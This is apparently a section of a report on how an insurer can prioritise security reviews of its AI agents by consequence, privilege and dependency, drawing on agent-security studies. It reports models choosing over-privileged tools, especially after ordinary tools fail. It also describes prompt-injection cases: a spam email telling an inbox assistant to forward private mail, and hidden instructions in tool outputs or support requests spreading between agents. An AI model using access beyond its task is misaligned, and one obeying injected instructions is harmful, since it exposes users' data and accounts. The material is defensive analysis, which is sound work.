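The IT support agent gets a 2 because its owner considered only its intended task, where the worst failure is a delay. But the agent has administrator rights over the staff directory, so it can change anyone's access. An attacker who gained control of it could take over the account of the head of claims payments. Canada's questionnaire would probably miss this risk too, because it covers decisions about a department's clients, and an internal IT agent makes no such decisions.

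Owners also have reasons to rate their systems low. A review takes up their time and may end in a list of repairs. The incentive is explicit in Canada, where only projects at Level II or above need a peer review before they go into service. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage a backlog of claims gives it 30 points under an earlier version of the questionnaire, which put it at Level I, with no peer review. The score may be fair, but the department supplied the answers. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes the same reliance on self-assessment in tools from Dubai and Ghana.

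One remedy is to have a second person confirm each rating. In Canada, this is the peer reviewers' first task, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025). They check the department's answers against the evidence to confirm the impact level, and the department must deal with any discrepancy before they continue. Levels II and III require at least one expert, and Level IV requires at least two. The guide warns against choosing anyone who worked on the project and against departments reviewing each other's systems. It suggests allowing one to three months for the review.

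Under this scheme, a project wrongly self-rated at Level I never reaches a peer reviewer. The insurer should therefore check low ratings at least as carefully as high ones before countersigning them. Checking all 400 at 15 minutes each would take 100 hours, about as long as six full reviews. The countersigner needs to spend some of that time examining the agent itself, because a check based only on what the owner wrote will add little.

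The insurer could also rate each agent by the worst action it could take, whatever its job. The IT support agent would then rise to 5, and the meeting assistant might too, because it can read files and send mail and so could send a customer's medical records to a stranger. This method corrects the most dangerous omissions, but someone first has to establish what every agent can do. Too many agents would also get high ratings. If 250 of the 400 workflows can open customer records, a high rating no longer distinguishes the denial recommender from an ordinary office assistant. The insurer would do better to base this rating on the intended task and rank access separately.

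A fixed list of high-consequence uses is the remedy that takes the least work, since applying it takes minutes. The insurer could decide that any agent involved in paying or denying claims, hiring staff or controlling accounts rates at least 4, whatever its owner thinks. US federal agencies use a similar list for their "high-impact" label, and banks' ratings of model materiality also limit an owner's discretion. The list would raise the IT support agent, the fraud flagger and perhaps the mail reader to 4. But it would also raise an agent that merely reminds managers about job interviews, and it would miss any harmful use that nobody had thought of. Someone has to keep it up to date, and owners may learn to describe their agents in words that avoid it.

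### Inferring consequences from tool descriptions

Software might check the owners' ratings by reading the descriptions of the tools each agent uses. Yan tested this alongside the supervision experiment, using 120 tools from a collection of 538 available through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Three people labelled each tool by what it does (such as read, delete, send or spend), how sensitive its data is, and whether it affects anyone besides the user. Their labels agreed closely. A language model then labelled the tools using the same categories, based on each tool's name, description and list of inputs.

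The model identified the main action correctly for 90% of the 100 tools that were not used to refine its instructions. It matched the full set of action labels for only 69%, so it often missed a secondary action or added a wrong one. Its labels matched the people's on data sensitivity for 78% of the tools and on outside effects for 87%. The sample deliberately included hard cases, so results on everyday tools might be better. Simpler methods did worse. Across all 120 tools, a search for words such as "delete" matched the full set of labels for 43%, compared with 72.5% for the model.

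Yan also simulated a user who forbids one category of action at a time. The model's labels let through 14% of the tools that belonged to the forbidden category and blocked 4% of those that didn't. Referring uncertain cases to a person reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs.

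These error rates are too high for a security barrier, as Yan concludes, but they are tolerable in a check on someone else's rating. A more serious limit is that the labels are based on what a tool's developer wrote about it. The experiment did not include deliberately misleading descriptions, and the people who made the reference labels never ran the tools or read their code.

Tool labels also reveal little about how an agent's work affects people. The denial recommender has the highest consequence rating, yet it may need only tools that read claims and save a note, which would look harmless. The IT support agent's tools would stand out because they handle credentials. The insurer can therefore use the labels to raise suspicion but never to lower a rating. Any agent rated 1 or 2 with a tool that spends money, deletes data or manages credentials would go to the countersigner first.

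## Ranking by privilege

Ranking by privilege orders agents by what they could do, regardless of their job. It therefore accounts for the IT support agent's administrator rights, which the agent's consequence rating left out.

The main argument for ranking by privilege is that an agent keeps its permissions when its behavior changes. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security research, gives the example of an agent with permission to read email, which it can use to summarize meeting notes or, if a malicious message steers it, to look for password reset links. The survey also proves that no method can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will stay within a set of permitted actions. A reviewer might still be able to decide this for one simple agent, but listing what an agent can reach is usually easier than predicting what it will do.

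### Effective authority

An agent's effective authority is the set of operations it can cause, each paired with the resource it affects. Reading claims, changing claims and reading payroll are therefore three separate entries. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) include both the operations an agent performs directly and those it can cause through a credential or tool server within its reach.

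A reviewer can work it out as follows:

1. List every credential the agent can use, including those stored in its tool servers.
2. Look up which operations each credential permits, and on which resources.
3. Add anything the tool servers can do on the computers they run on.
4. If any of these operations would give the agent another credential or wider rights, add those too, and repeat until nothing new turns up.
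5. Take out whatever a control outside the model reliably blocks.

Parkinson and colleagues, for example, describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, a site where developers store code in repositories, through GitHub's own MCP server. A user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which requires two read-only tools. If the user logs in with an older type of access token, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every repository the user can access. For a user with 50 repositories, that is up to 40 × 50 = 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, of which the task requires two.

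A newer, fine-grained token could limit the agent to reading that one repository. People choose the broad token because the agent may later need write access to fix a failing build, or access to another repository.

An agent's tool list is a poor guide to its authority. GitHub (2026) explains that its server hides tools that an older type of token has no permission to use. With a fine-grained token, the server shows every tool, and GitHub's API refuses forbidden requests. An agent with the safer, fine-grained token may therefore have the longer tool list.

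Tool servers that run on the agent's own computer need a separate check. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, note that these servers typically inherit all the privileges of the program that starts them, so a server that looks up map locations may also be able to read private files. Their software reads a server's source code and lists the access the server needs, and a second component enforces the list. They sent 96 of these lists to the servers' developers, and those who replied accepted 80.9% without changes. Where nothing enforces such a list, the reviewer should assume that the server can do anything its host account can.

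### The right to grant rights

Some permissions are dangerous mainly because they can be used to gain others. Teams that manage accounts and logins commonly assign the top tier to any account that controls other accounts, even if it never opens a customer record. They also include accounts that control a top-tier account indirectly, which they find by drawing a network with an arrow from one account to another whenever the first can reset the second's password, change its permissions or add itself to the second's group. They then search the network for routes to the most powerful accounts. This search may show that a help desk account with few rights of its own is two steps from control of the whole directory.

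The insurer's record for the IT support agent lists only the staff directory. But the agent could take over the account of the head of claims payments, so its effective authority also includes paying claims, unless a second login check blocks the takeover. The platforms' own classifications reflect the same concern. Parkinson and colleagues note that AWS separates permissions management from ordinary write access, and that GitHub's repository roles range from read to admin.

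### Authority passed to other agents

An agent that splits up a job may pass its authority to the sub-agents that do the parts. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a rule that stops authority from growing along the way. Each agent has a scope made up of the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it may not perform (X). A sub-agent's scope combines its parent's with the one for its own role:

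S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

A sub-agent gets only the permissions that appear in both its parent's scope and its own role's scope, and it is bound by the prohibitions in either. If the parent may read and change claims, and the sub-agent's role allows it to read claims and payroll, the sub-agent can only read claims.

Muruaga tested software that enforces this rule and limits actions unrelated to the task. The tests inserted an attacker's action directly into an agent's run, as if the attacker already controlled the model. The software reduced the success rate of attempts to send data out from between 75% and 100%, depending on the setting, to zero. It reduced destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%.

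The protection depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. In a separate test, the software blocked all 544 attempts at data theft, but 39.9% succeeded after Muruaga removed one pair from the list. An attacker can also evade the protection by spreading the steps over two sessions, because the software tracks each session separately. The safeguards also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions and by 13.9 when nobody could.

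When calculating an agent's effective authority, a reviewer can subtract the actions that software blocks. Actions restricted only by an instruction in the prompt, such as "always ask before deleting", still count because the model can ignore the instruction.

### Scoring the seven agents

Parkinson and colleagues suggest a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or permissions. They intended the weights for pricing temporary access, but the insurer can adapt them to rank agents by taking the weight for an agent's highest class of access to each system and adding these up.

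| Agent | Access | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IT support agent | Administers the staff directory (9) | 9 |
| Meeting assistant | Reads files (1), sends mail (3), changes calendars (3) | 7 |
| Claims payer | Reads the claims database (1), makes payments (3) | 4 |
| Denial recommender | Reads claims (1) and policies (1) | 2 |
| Fraud flagger | Reads claims (1) and past payments (1) | 2 |
| Mail reader | Reads claim letters (1) | 1 |
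| Copywriter | Reads product descriptions (1) | 1 |

With time for two reviews, the insurer would pick the IT support agent and the meeting assistant. Their owners gave both a 2 for consequence, so the insurer would pick neither if it ranked by consequence.

The order of the three classes is easy to defend, but the weights are arbitrary, as Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the meeting assistant would rank first with 5 points, and the IT support agent would tie with the claims payer at 3. The heavy weight for administering roughly accounts for everything an administrator could later obtain.

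Scores also depend on where reviewers draw the line between "write" and "administer" access. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, labelled 3,264 tools with the same three classes. An independent rater checked 150 of them and agreed on 82%. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the researchers had chosen "write" and the rater "administer". Making the same change to the claims payer's access to the payment system would raise that agent's score from 4 to 10 and rank it above the IT support agent. The insurer therefore needs a written definition with examples. One borderline tool in the study changes an employee's manager by writing directly to the database, bypassing the usual checks, and the researchers labelled it "administer".

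### Why counting tools inflates scores

Adding up the weights of an agent's tools would overrate agents that have many tools for the same system, though it may seem simpler because a tool list is easy to export. The coding assistant with the broad GitHub token would score about 72, from 24 reading tools and 16 writing tools. That is eight times the IT support agent's score, even though those tools all reach a single site. An agent with a dozen ways to read the same calendar would also outrank the IT support agent.

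Tool counts also change when a supplier repackages its product. GitHub (2025) merged its tools for handling proposed code changes into "fewer, more powerful tools". Any agent using them would have scored lower on a tool count, even though its authority stayed the same.

Adding up points across systems reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. An agent with read-only access to ten systems scores 10 and outranks an administrator of the directory. Capping the points for minor access would help. The insurer also has to decide once whether its mail, files and calendars are one system or three, because treating them as one would cut the meeting assistant's score from 7 to 3.

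### Dangerous combinations

A sum treats permissions as if they were independent, but some are much more dangerous together. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) deals with the most common case. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes input from untrusted sources.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
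- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

Meta's example is an assistant that manages a user's inbox. An attacker sends a spam message instructing the assistant to forward the user's private mail to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so the developer can stop it by limiting the assistant to mail from trusted senders, keeping private data away from it, or having a person approve what it sends. If a task requires all three, Meta says the agent should not work without supervision.

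People can create this combination without noticing. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and the customer support system. Each connection is reasonable, but together they could allow an instruction hidden in a support request to make the agent send out warehouse data. Errico and colleagues work for companies that sell security and compliance products, though their example depends only on how the systems connect.

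At the insurer, the meeting assistant has all three properties if it reads documents from outside the company. The claims payer also has all three, although its record lists only internal systems, because it acts on text that the mail reader passes on from claim letters. A reviewer who checked each agent separately might treat the mail reader's records as trusted input and miss this. The IT support agent has the highest score, but it would pass Meta's test if only employees can send it requests, because it would then have just two of the properties. Meta warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and an administrator's mistake could lock everyone out.

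Parkinson and colleagues apply the rule by multiplying the cost of an agent's access by 1 / (1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the agent already has. The multiplier is 1.5 for an agent with one of Meta's three properties and 3 for an agent with two. It would be infinite with all three, so the system refuses the request. An agent keeps each property for the rest of the session, because text it has read stays in its context after it loses access to the source.

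A triage team ranks agents that are already running, so an infinite score would be of little use. The insurer can instead flag every agent with all three properties and look at the flag alongside the score.

### AgentRiskBOM

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, offer a fuller method based on a bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of what a system is made of. Theirs lists what an agent is allowed to do. A formula then gives each agent a score out of 100 based on six inputs:

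- its autonomy level;
- the risk tier of its most dangerous tool;
- the sensitivity of its data;
- its exposure to the outside;
- how long its memory lasts;
- weak governance, such as missing approval steps, missing logs or overly broad credentials.

Dutta and Moharir filled in the list for 13 open-source agents, including coding assistants, agents that search documents, and multi-agent systems. Seven of the 13 were in the high-risk quadrant, meaning they had high autonomy and at least one high-risk tool. The average score was 53.5, and AutoGPT, which carries out open-ended tasks, had the highest at 71.

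To check the scores, the researchers ranked the same agents with a second formula that used different weights. The rank correlation between the two was 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The formulas gave an agent the same label, such as "moderate" or "elevated", only 46% of the time, which suggests the order is more reliable than the labels. With only 13 agents, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. Both formulas came from the same researchers and used the same declared facts, so an error in an agent's entry would distort both scores. The result is evidence that the rankings are consistent, but it doesn't show whether the top-ranked agents are the most dangerous.

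In another test, Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to the agents' lists, such as adding a tool, raising an autonomy level or switching off logging. Their software detected all 33 and identified the type of each, largely because every change was to a field that the software compares. The test shows that the comparison works, but not that the software would detect a new permission that nobody had declared.

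The comparisons with older formats also favor AgentRiskBOM by design. It covers 14 of 16 capabilities, while a standard software bill of materials covers one, but Dutta and Moharir chose the 16, and most concern agents. Similarly, it reveals all the risk categories in their library because it has the fields that the library requires.

The insurer could still use the format, especially for detecting declared changes between reviews. The quadrant would help less with triage, because if the same share of the insurer's 400 workflows fell into the high-risk quadrant, about 215 would qualify for the 100 reviews it can do in a year. The study also describes agents as their developers publish them, whereas an agent's authority at the insurer would depend on the credentials the insurer gives it.

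### What privilege scores miss

The denial recommender scores only 2, although it has the highest consequence rating of the seven agents. A list of its permissions would not reveal the risk in its advice, because the employee who acts on that advice uses their own permissions.

The mail reader scores 1, although it can influence payments without any access to the payment system. If it misreads an amount in a letter, the claims payer may use its own permission to pay the wrong sum. Adding the payer's authority to the mail reader's would overstate the mail reader's influence, because it can't make the payer take arbitrary actions.

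The weights also don't reflect confidentiality. Parkinson and colleagues treat reading private data as an ordinary read and handle its sensitivity through the forbidden combinations. An agent that can open every customer's medical file therefore gets 1 point, the same as the copywriter gets for reading product descriptions. The insurer could record each system's sensitivity next to the score, as AgentRiskBOM does.

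### How common excess access is

Several studies find that automated systems have far more access than they need, but their headline figures measure different things.

*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 GitHub workflows, which are automated scripts that test and publish code and usually involve no AI. It classed 99.8% of them as over-privileged because they could write to their repository. GitHub gave workflows write access by default at the time, and only about 900, or 0.2%, set their own permissions. The 99.8% figure therefore measures how many workflows kept the default. Some of those probably did need write access, since the researchers had selected repositories where workflows make updates or use GitHub's programming interface.

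The figure also predates GitHub's decision to make read-only access the default for new organizations and repositories, which left existing ones unchanged (GitHub, 2023). The lesson for agents is that most people will keep whatever access a platform grants at the start.

The main evidence on agents concerns how they use excess access. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six could complete the task, but the ordinary tools could fail with a temporary error. A choice counted as over-privileged if the model used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of the tasks.

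The rates ranged from 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to less than 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have since replaced these. The problem got worse when ordinary tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in five tasks, but it switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. An agent can therefore use excess access because a service is briefly down, even without an attacker. The tasks were built to offer this choice, so the percentages don't predict how often this happens in a real company.

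In their later experiment on the same tasks, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues added each tool's privilege level to its description. This cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, though most models only delayed using powerful tools until they had tried the ordinary ones. Adding an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool helped more. In the best case, the share of tasks that a model completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

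Agents can also gain excess access through skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. *SkillScope* (2026) reports that over-privileged actions are widespread in published skills and come mainly from the written instructions, so scanning only the code would miss most of them.

### Removing access before reviewing

Much of this access can be removed without a full review. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that withholding a credential works no matter how capable or evasive the agent is, because an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have. This is true as long as the agent has no other route to the same access, such as the right to grant itself more permissions.

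Finding unneeded access mostly means comparing what an agent is allowed to do with what it has done. GitHub (2023) released a tool that does this for workflows by monitoring their runs and recommending the minimum permissions. Some changes require only a single setting. For example, GitHub (2025) lets users load two named tools instead of the 27 in the standard groups. This shortens the tool list but doesn't reduce the token's permissions, so narrowing the token is safer.

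Suppose 80 of the insurer's workflows have write access that they never use, and removing it takes an hour per workflow. Removing it from all 80 would take 80 hours, compared with 1,280 hours to review them in full. It would also improve the ranking, because the remaining high scores would belong to agents that use their access.

Asking employees to approve risky actions is a weaker substitute. Yan's experiment found an even higher approval rate than 40% in another group, whose members first wrote their own permission rules and then approved 67% of the excessive actions that the rules referred to them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a similar pattern outside the laboratory: users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts, though many of those requests were presumably harmless.

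The insurer could start with its two highest-scoring agents. It could replace the IT support agent's administrator rights with permission to reset passwords for ordinary staff, excluding anyone who can make payments or manage accounts. If that counts as write access, the agent's score falls from 9 to 3. The insurer could also give the meeting assistant read-only access to calendars and let it email only colleagues, which would lower its score from 7 to 5 and remove its channel to the outside. If each change took two hours, both would take four, compared with 32 hours for two full reviews.

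An agent may need a permission only once a year, for instance to close the accounts, so the insurer should record each permission it removes and make it quick to restore. Removing permissions also does little for the claims payer, which needs both of its permissions to do its job. After the changes it would have the second-highest score, and only a review could show whether it uses those permissions safely.

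## Ranking by dependency

Ranking by dependency orders components by how much else would go wrong if they failed. At the insurer, the mail reader scored only 1 for consequence and 1 for privilege, but it ranks higher under this method because three other agents act on the records it produces. Most of the evidence for this approach comes from software development, where people have spent years working out which shared code to inspect first.

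### How far one package reaches

Most programs use packages, which are pieces of code that other people publish. Packages use other packages, so a program also relies on code its developers never chose. In March 2016, a small utility called left-pad disappeared from npm, the main source of JavaScript packages. A large share of npm's other packages became unavailable because they depended on it, directly or through other packages.

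*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped 676,539 npm packages and about 4.5 million links between them. The study identified which other packages each one trusts, meaning those it relies on directly or indirectly. A developer needs this information when deciding whether to install a package. The study also identified each package's reach, which is its downstream set, or everything that relies on it. Reach is the measure needed for choosing which packages to inspect.

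By 2018 an average npm package had only 2.8 direct dependencies, but installing it meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, the people who can publish new versions. The five packages with the greatest reach each affected between 134,774 and 166,086 others. Twenty maintainers together could affect more than half of npm. Attackers can also use packages with less reach. One attacker tricked the maintainer of event-stream into handing over publishing rights, and 1,165 other packages had at least as much reach as event-stream.

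Inspecting the 300 most relied-on packages, less than 0.05% of the total, would halve the number of uninspected packages that an average package trusts, and inspecting 1,500 would cut it to a tenth. This is the most encouraging result for a small review team, but it assumes that inspection settles whether a package is safe. Inspectors would also have to review new releases continually. One new release of each of the top 400 packages would give them more than 100,000 changed lines of code to read.

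### The Criticality Score

Few people have a complete map like this, so the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, estimates importance from public signs of activity. Securing Critical Projects WG's *criticality score*, which uses a formula by the programmer Rob Pike, gives each open-source project a number between 0 and 1:

C = (1 / Σαᵢ) × Σ [αᵢ × log(1 + Sᵢ) / log(1 + max(Sᵢ, Tᵢ))].

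Sᵢ is the project's value for one of ten measures, αᵢ is that measure's weight, and Tᵢ is the threshold above which a higher value does not raise the score further. In the table, a commit is a saved change to the code, and an issue is a reported problem or request.

| Measure | Weight | Threshold | Why it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months since the project began | 1 | 120 | Older projects are more likely to be widely used |
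| Months since the last update | −1 | 120 | People are less likely to rely on unmaintained projects |
| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 | Wide involvement suggests importance |
| Organizations they belong to | 1 | 10 | Several organizations may depend on the project |
| Commits per week, last year | 1 | 1,000 | Slight sign of importance, and more chances for flaws |
| Releases, last year | 0.5 | 26 | Frequent releases suggest that users depend on it |
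| Issues closed, last 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | Contributors are dealing with users' problems |
| Issues updated, last 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | Contributors are active |
| Comments per issue, last 90 days | 1 | 15 | Users are active |
| Mentions in commit messages | 2 | 500,000 | Other projects probably use it |

The weights add up to 8.5. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on many computers, earns 8.424 points, which gives it a score of 0.991. The explanation in the Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* divides by 9.5, the total without the negative weight, so its sample project should score 0.941, not 0.841.

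Only the last measure concerns dependents directly, and the logarithm shrinks large differences in it. If Kubernetes had 39,830 mentions instead of 454,393, its score would fall by only 0.04. Activity affects the score far more. An invented library with 500,000 mentions, written by one person 100 months ago, last updated two years ago and with no recent activity, would score 0.32, while Kubernetes would score 0.76 even with no mentions. An organization that ranked its agents this way would review the ones people are actively improving and neglect an old one that everything else relies on.

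### What the censuses counted

Two censuses of open-source software used data on installed or deployed software. The Linux Foundation's Core Infrastructure Initiative published the first in 2015, a year after the discovery of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. The organizers took the packages that Debian Linux users installed most, added some by hand, and scored 428 projects for risk from 1 to 13 (*revisiting the 2015 open source census*, 2026). A project gained points for factors such as popularity, past vulnerabilities and exposure to untrusted data, and could gain up to 5 points for having had no contributors in the past year.

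Inactivity therefore raised a project's score in the census but lowers its Criticality Score. Both choices are defensible, because the census was meant to find neglected projects and the Criticality Score is meant to find important ones. The top of the census list was also useful. The library libexpat, which reads structured documents, ranked first with 13 points, received funding and is now actively maintained.

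The second census, by the Linux Foundation and Harvard's Lab for Innovation Science (2022), identified more than a thousand of the most widely deployed application libraries. Its data came from commercial scans of software that companies and public bodies were running in 2020. *Apples and apples?* (Plate, 2022) calculated the Criticality Score for 1,342 of the 1,833 packages in the census. The average was only 0.45, the lowest was 0.02, and few of the projects were among the 200 with the highest scores in their programming language. One likely reason is that public data cover a library's use in open-source projects but not in private ones. The insurer can avoid this problem by counting the links among its own agents.

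### Log4j and xz

Log4j, a free library that records what a program does, was part of thousands of software packages when a severe flaw in it became public in December 2021. The flaw came in with a feature that the volunteer developers accepted in 2013. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US inquiry, concluded that a focused review by someone with the right security experience could have found the flaw, but the volunteers did not have the resources for one.

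There was no list of where Log4j was in use, so organizations had to search for it while attackers did the same. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, more than 20 times the 1,600 hours that the insurer has for reviews each year. The board found fewer attacks than many experts had predicted, so most of the effort went into searching and repairing. A scoring formula couldn't have helped, because Log4j wasn't in the 2015 census, which focused on the basic components of Linux.

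The compression tool xz was in row 254 of the 428-row list, with a score of 6. A reviewer had commented, "Vital, a vulnerability here could be very serious". But xz got no points for neglect because the data recorded five contributors in the previous year, although in practice one exhausted person did the work. The Wilson Center's *How to Secure Open Source Software* reports that someone using the name Jia Tan then spent two years doing mostly harmless work on the project, while fake accounts pressed the maintainer to accept help. The census formula would have rated xz as safer for gaining a second active contributor, but in February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor to two versions of it.

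These cases suggest recording reach and attention separately. For each component, the insurer can list how much relies on it, who owns it, and when it was last reviewed. A component with many dependents and no review date is in the position Log4j was in. Reviewers also need a way to move a component up the list with a written reason, because the person who commented on xz was right and the formula could not take the comment into account.

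### A dependency graph for agents

A dependency graph for agents needs at least four kinds of node: agents, shared tools and MCP servers, base models, and shared credentials. Each arrow runs from a component to whatever relies on it. The measures below count only agents, even when applied to a server or credential, because agents are the nodes that affect people.

- **Direct dependents** are the agents one arrow away.
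- **The downstream set** contains every agent that someone can reach by following arrows from the component. Each agent counts once, however many routes lead to it.
- **Consequence-weighted reach** is the component's own consequence rating plus the ratings of all the agents in its downstream set. A server or login has no rating of its own, so it starts at 0.

One practitioner interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) asked for a picture of an application's second- and third-degree connections, to show how far a failure could spread.

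| Agent | Direct dependents | Downstream set | Consequence-weighted reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | 3 | 3 | 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 = 12 |
| Fraud flagger | 2 | 2 | 2 + 4 + 5 = 11 |
| Denial recommender | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Claims payer | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| IT support agent | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Meeting assistant | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Copywriter | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With time for two reviews, the insurer would pick the mail reader and the fraud flagger. Each agent has as many direct dependents as downstream agents here only because the example is small. If the mail reader fed only the fraud flagger, it would have one direct dependent but still three agents downstream.

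The mail reader would outrank the fraud flagger whatever ratings the owners had given, because its downstream set contains the flagger and everything the flagger feeds. In any graph without loops, a component ranks above everything downstream of it. This can produce silly results. An agent that renamed scanned letters before the mail reader opened them would come first on the list, though a bad file name might do no harm. Whoever draws an arrow should therefore ask whether a wrong output would pass along it unnoticed, and whether the dependent agent could work without the component. If a wrong output would be caught and an outage would do no harm, they can leave the arrow out.

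Adding ratings also brings back the problem with ordinal scales, since five agents rated 1 count the same as one rated 5. It is safer to sort components by the highest rating found in the component or any agent downstream of it, then break ties by the number of downstream agents. The mail reader, the fraud flagger and the denial recommender would all get a 5, and the tie-break would put them in that order. The insurer would review the same two agents.

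The graph can also reveal components that a list of agents would omit. Suppose the fraud flagger, the claims payer and the denial recommender all query the claims database through one tool server. The server's reach is 2 + 4 + 5 = 11, the same as the fraud flagger's, but it isn't one of the 400 workflows, so nobody would have scheduled a review of it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes how an attack could spread from such a server. An attacker maliciously updates one of its tools, which still returns the expected data but adds hidden instructions. An agent that summarizes the data for another agent may also pass on the instructions, so they can reach agents that never contacted the server.

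If the fraud flagger and the denial recommender share a database login, staff who revoke it to stop one agent will also stop the other. Giving each agent its own login removes the shared login from the dependency graph and takes much less time than a review.

### What happens when an agent fails its test

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) uses a similar graph for financial institutions, alongside a materiality score for each agent. Its inventory would control which agents may run. An agent that fails its own behavioral test gets the status "failed". An agent that passes is still "blocked" if any agent upstream of it has failed or is blocked.

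They prove that the blocked agents are exactly those downstream of a failure, apart from any that fail their own tests. One half follows directly from the rule, which blocks agents that have a failed agent upstream. For the other half, every blocked agent was blocked by an upstream agent that either failed or was itself blocked. Tracing these causes upstream must end somewhere, because the graph is finite and has no loops. It can end only at a failed agent, since a blocked one always has another cause further upstream.

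Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 agents with 15 links and made one agent fail, an orchestrator that executes trades. The rule blocked two agents that relied on the orchestrator directly and four that relied on it through other agents, and left the other ten running. Two of these six agents were blocked even though they also received data directly from a healthy agent. Since the proof guarantees this outcome, the simulation mainly confirms that the software follows the rule. It doesn't show how often real failures spread this way, and the rule assumes that they always do. If the insurer applied the rule after a failed test of the mail reader, all three of its claims agents would stop, including any that could have worked from records checked by an employee.

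The method also adds penalties to the risk scores of blocked agents, with 15 points for each failed agent upstream and 5 for each blocked one. A minor agent that formats reports went from 4.8 to 29.8, while the orchestrator that caused the problem stayed at 35.2. The penalties help staff see which agents a failure has affected, but they don't help with triage, because they apply to the dependents and are all zero until something fails. A triage team has to choose what to audit before anyone knows what will fail, so it should raise the scores of components that others depend on.

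To rank agents by dependency, a reviewer can count the agents downstream of each one in the published graph. The orchestrator has six, the credit decision engine and the portfolio risk aggregator have four each, and the capital reporter and the position limit monitor have three each. The materiality score places the position limit monitor a tier below the capital reporter, so a reviewer using that score alone would probably reach the monitor later.

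### Loops

Agents often send work back for correction. Suppose the denial recommender returns unclear records to the mail reader, which reads the letter again. The mail reader, fraud flagger and denial recommender then form a loop in which each is downstream of the other two. Each has a downstream set of three agents and a reach of 12, so the ranking can no longer separate them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) notes the same difficulty in networks of companies, where a loop has no clear upstream or downstream.

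Narayanan and Nagaraj remove loops by copying each agent in the loop once for every round, up to a fixed limit. This suits a system that has to decide what may run next. In triage it could inflate the numbers, because three agents that loop ten times become 30 nodes. The insurer would do better to treat the loop as one item with a single rank, review its members together if there is time, and otherwise choose among them by consequence or privilege.

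### Links that nobody declared

Existing configuration files can supply much of the graph. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that 85.2% of the applications it examined keep their list of MCP servers in a configuration file. But these files are easy to miss. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a detector that reads only the files in a user's profile, so it overlooks any server declared in a project's folder.

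*AgentFlow* (2026) builds dependency graphs from the code of agent programs. It argues that a bill of materials for agents should record which tools each agent can call, which resources those tools access, and how information moves through memory. Memory matters because it can link two agents that never contact each other. If the denial recommender consults product descriptions written by the copywriter, the copywriter's reach rises from 1 to 6, which moves the copywriter into third place. The two agents' owners may not think of this as a connection. One way to find such links is to compare the folders and databases that some agents write to with those that others read.

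Code and configuration files are also limited because they list the links an agent could use, while logs record those it has used. In ordinary software, the calls to a library are fixed in the code, so an analyst can list them in advance. An agent chooses among its tools while it works, and it may look up another agent in a registry and hand it a task. For ranking, the insurer could count the links that appeared in the past year's logs, plus any that an owner says are rarely used. Otherwise, an agent that can call hundreds of others but has called only four would add hundreds of arrows to the graph. It is better to treat the unused links as excess access and remove them.

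A skill that looks harmless can also bring in many undeclared dependencies. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) studied published agent skills and found that most bring in little beyond what they declare. But one skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 declared three other skills and no software packages, and ended up importing 1,754 packages. The study also found that the 20 most popular skills receive 14.12% of all links between skills, so reviewing them would help but would cover only about one link in seven.

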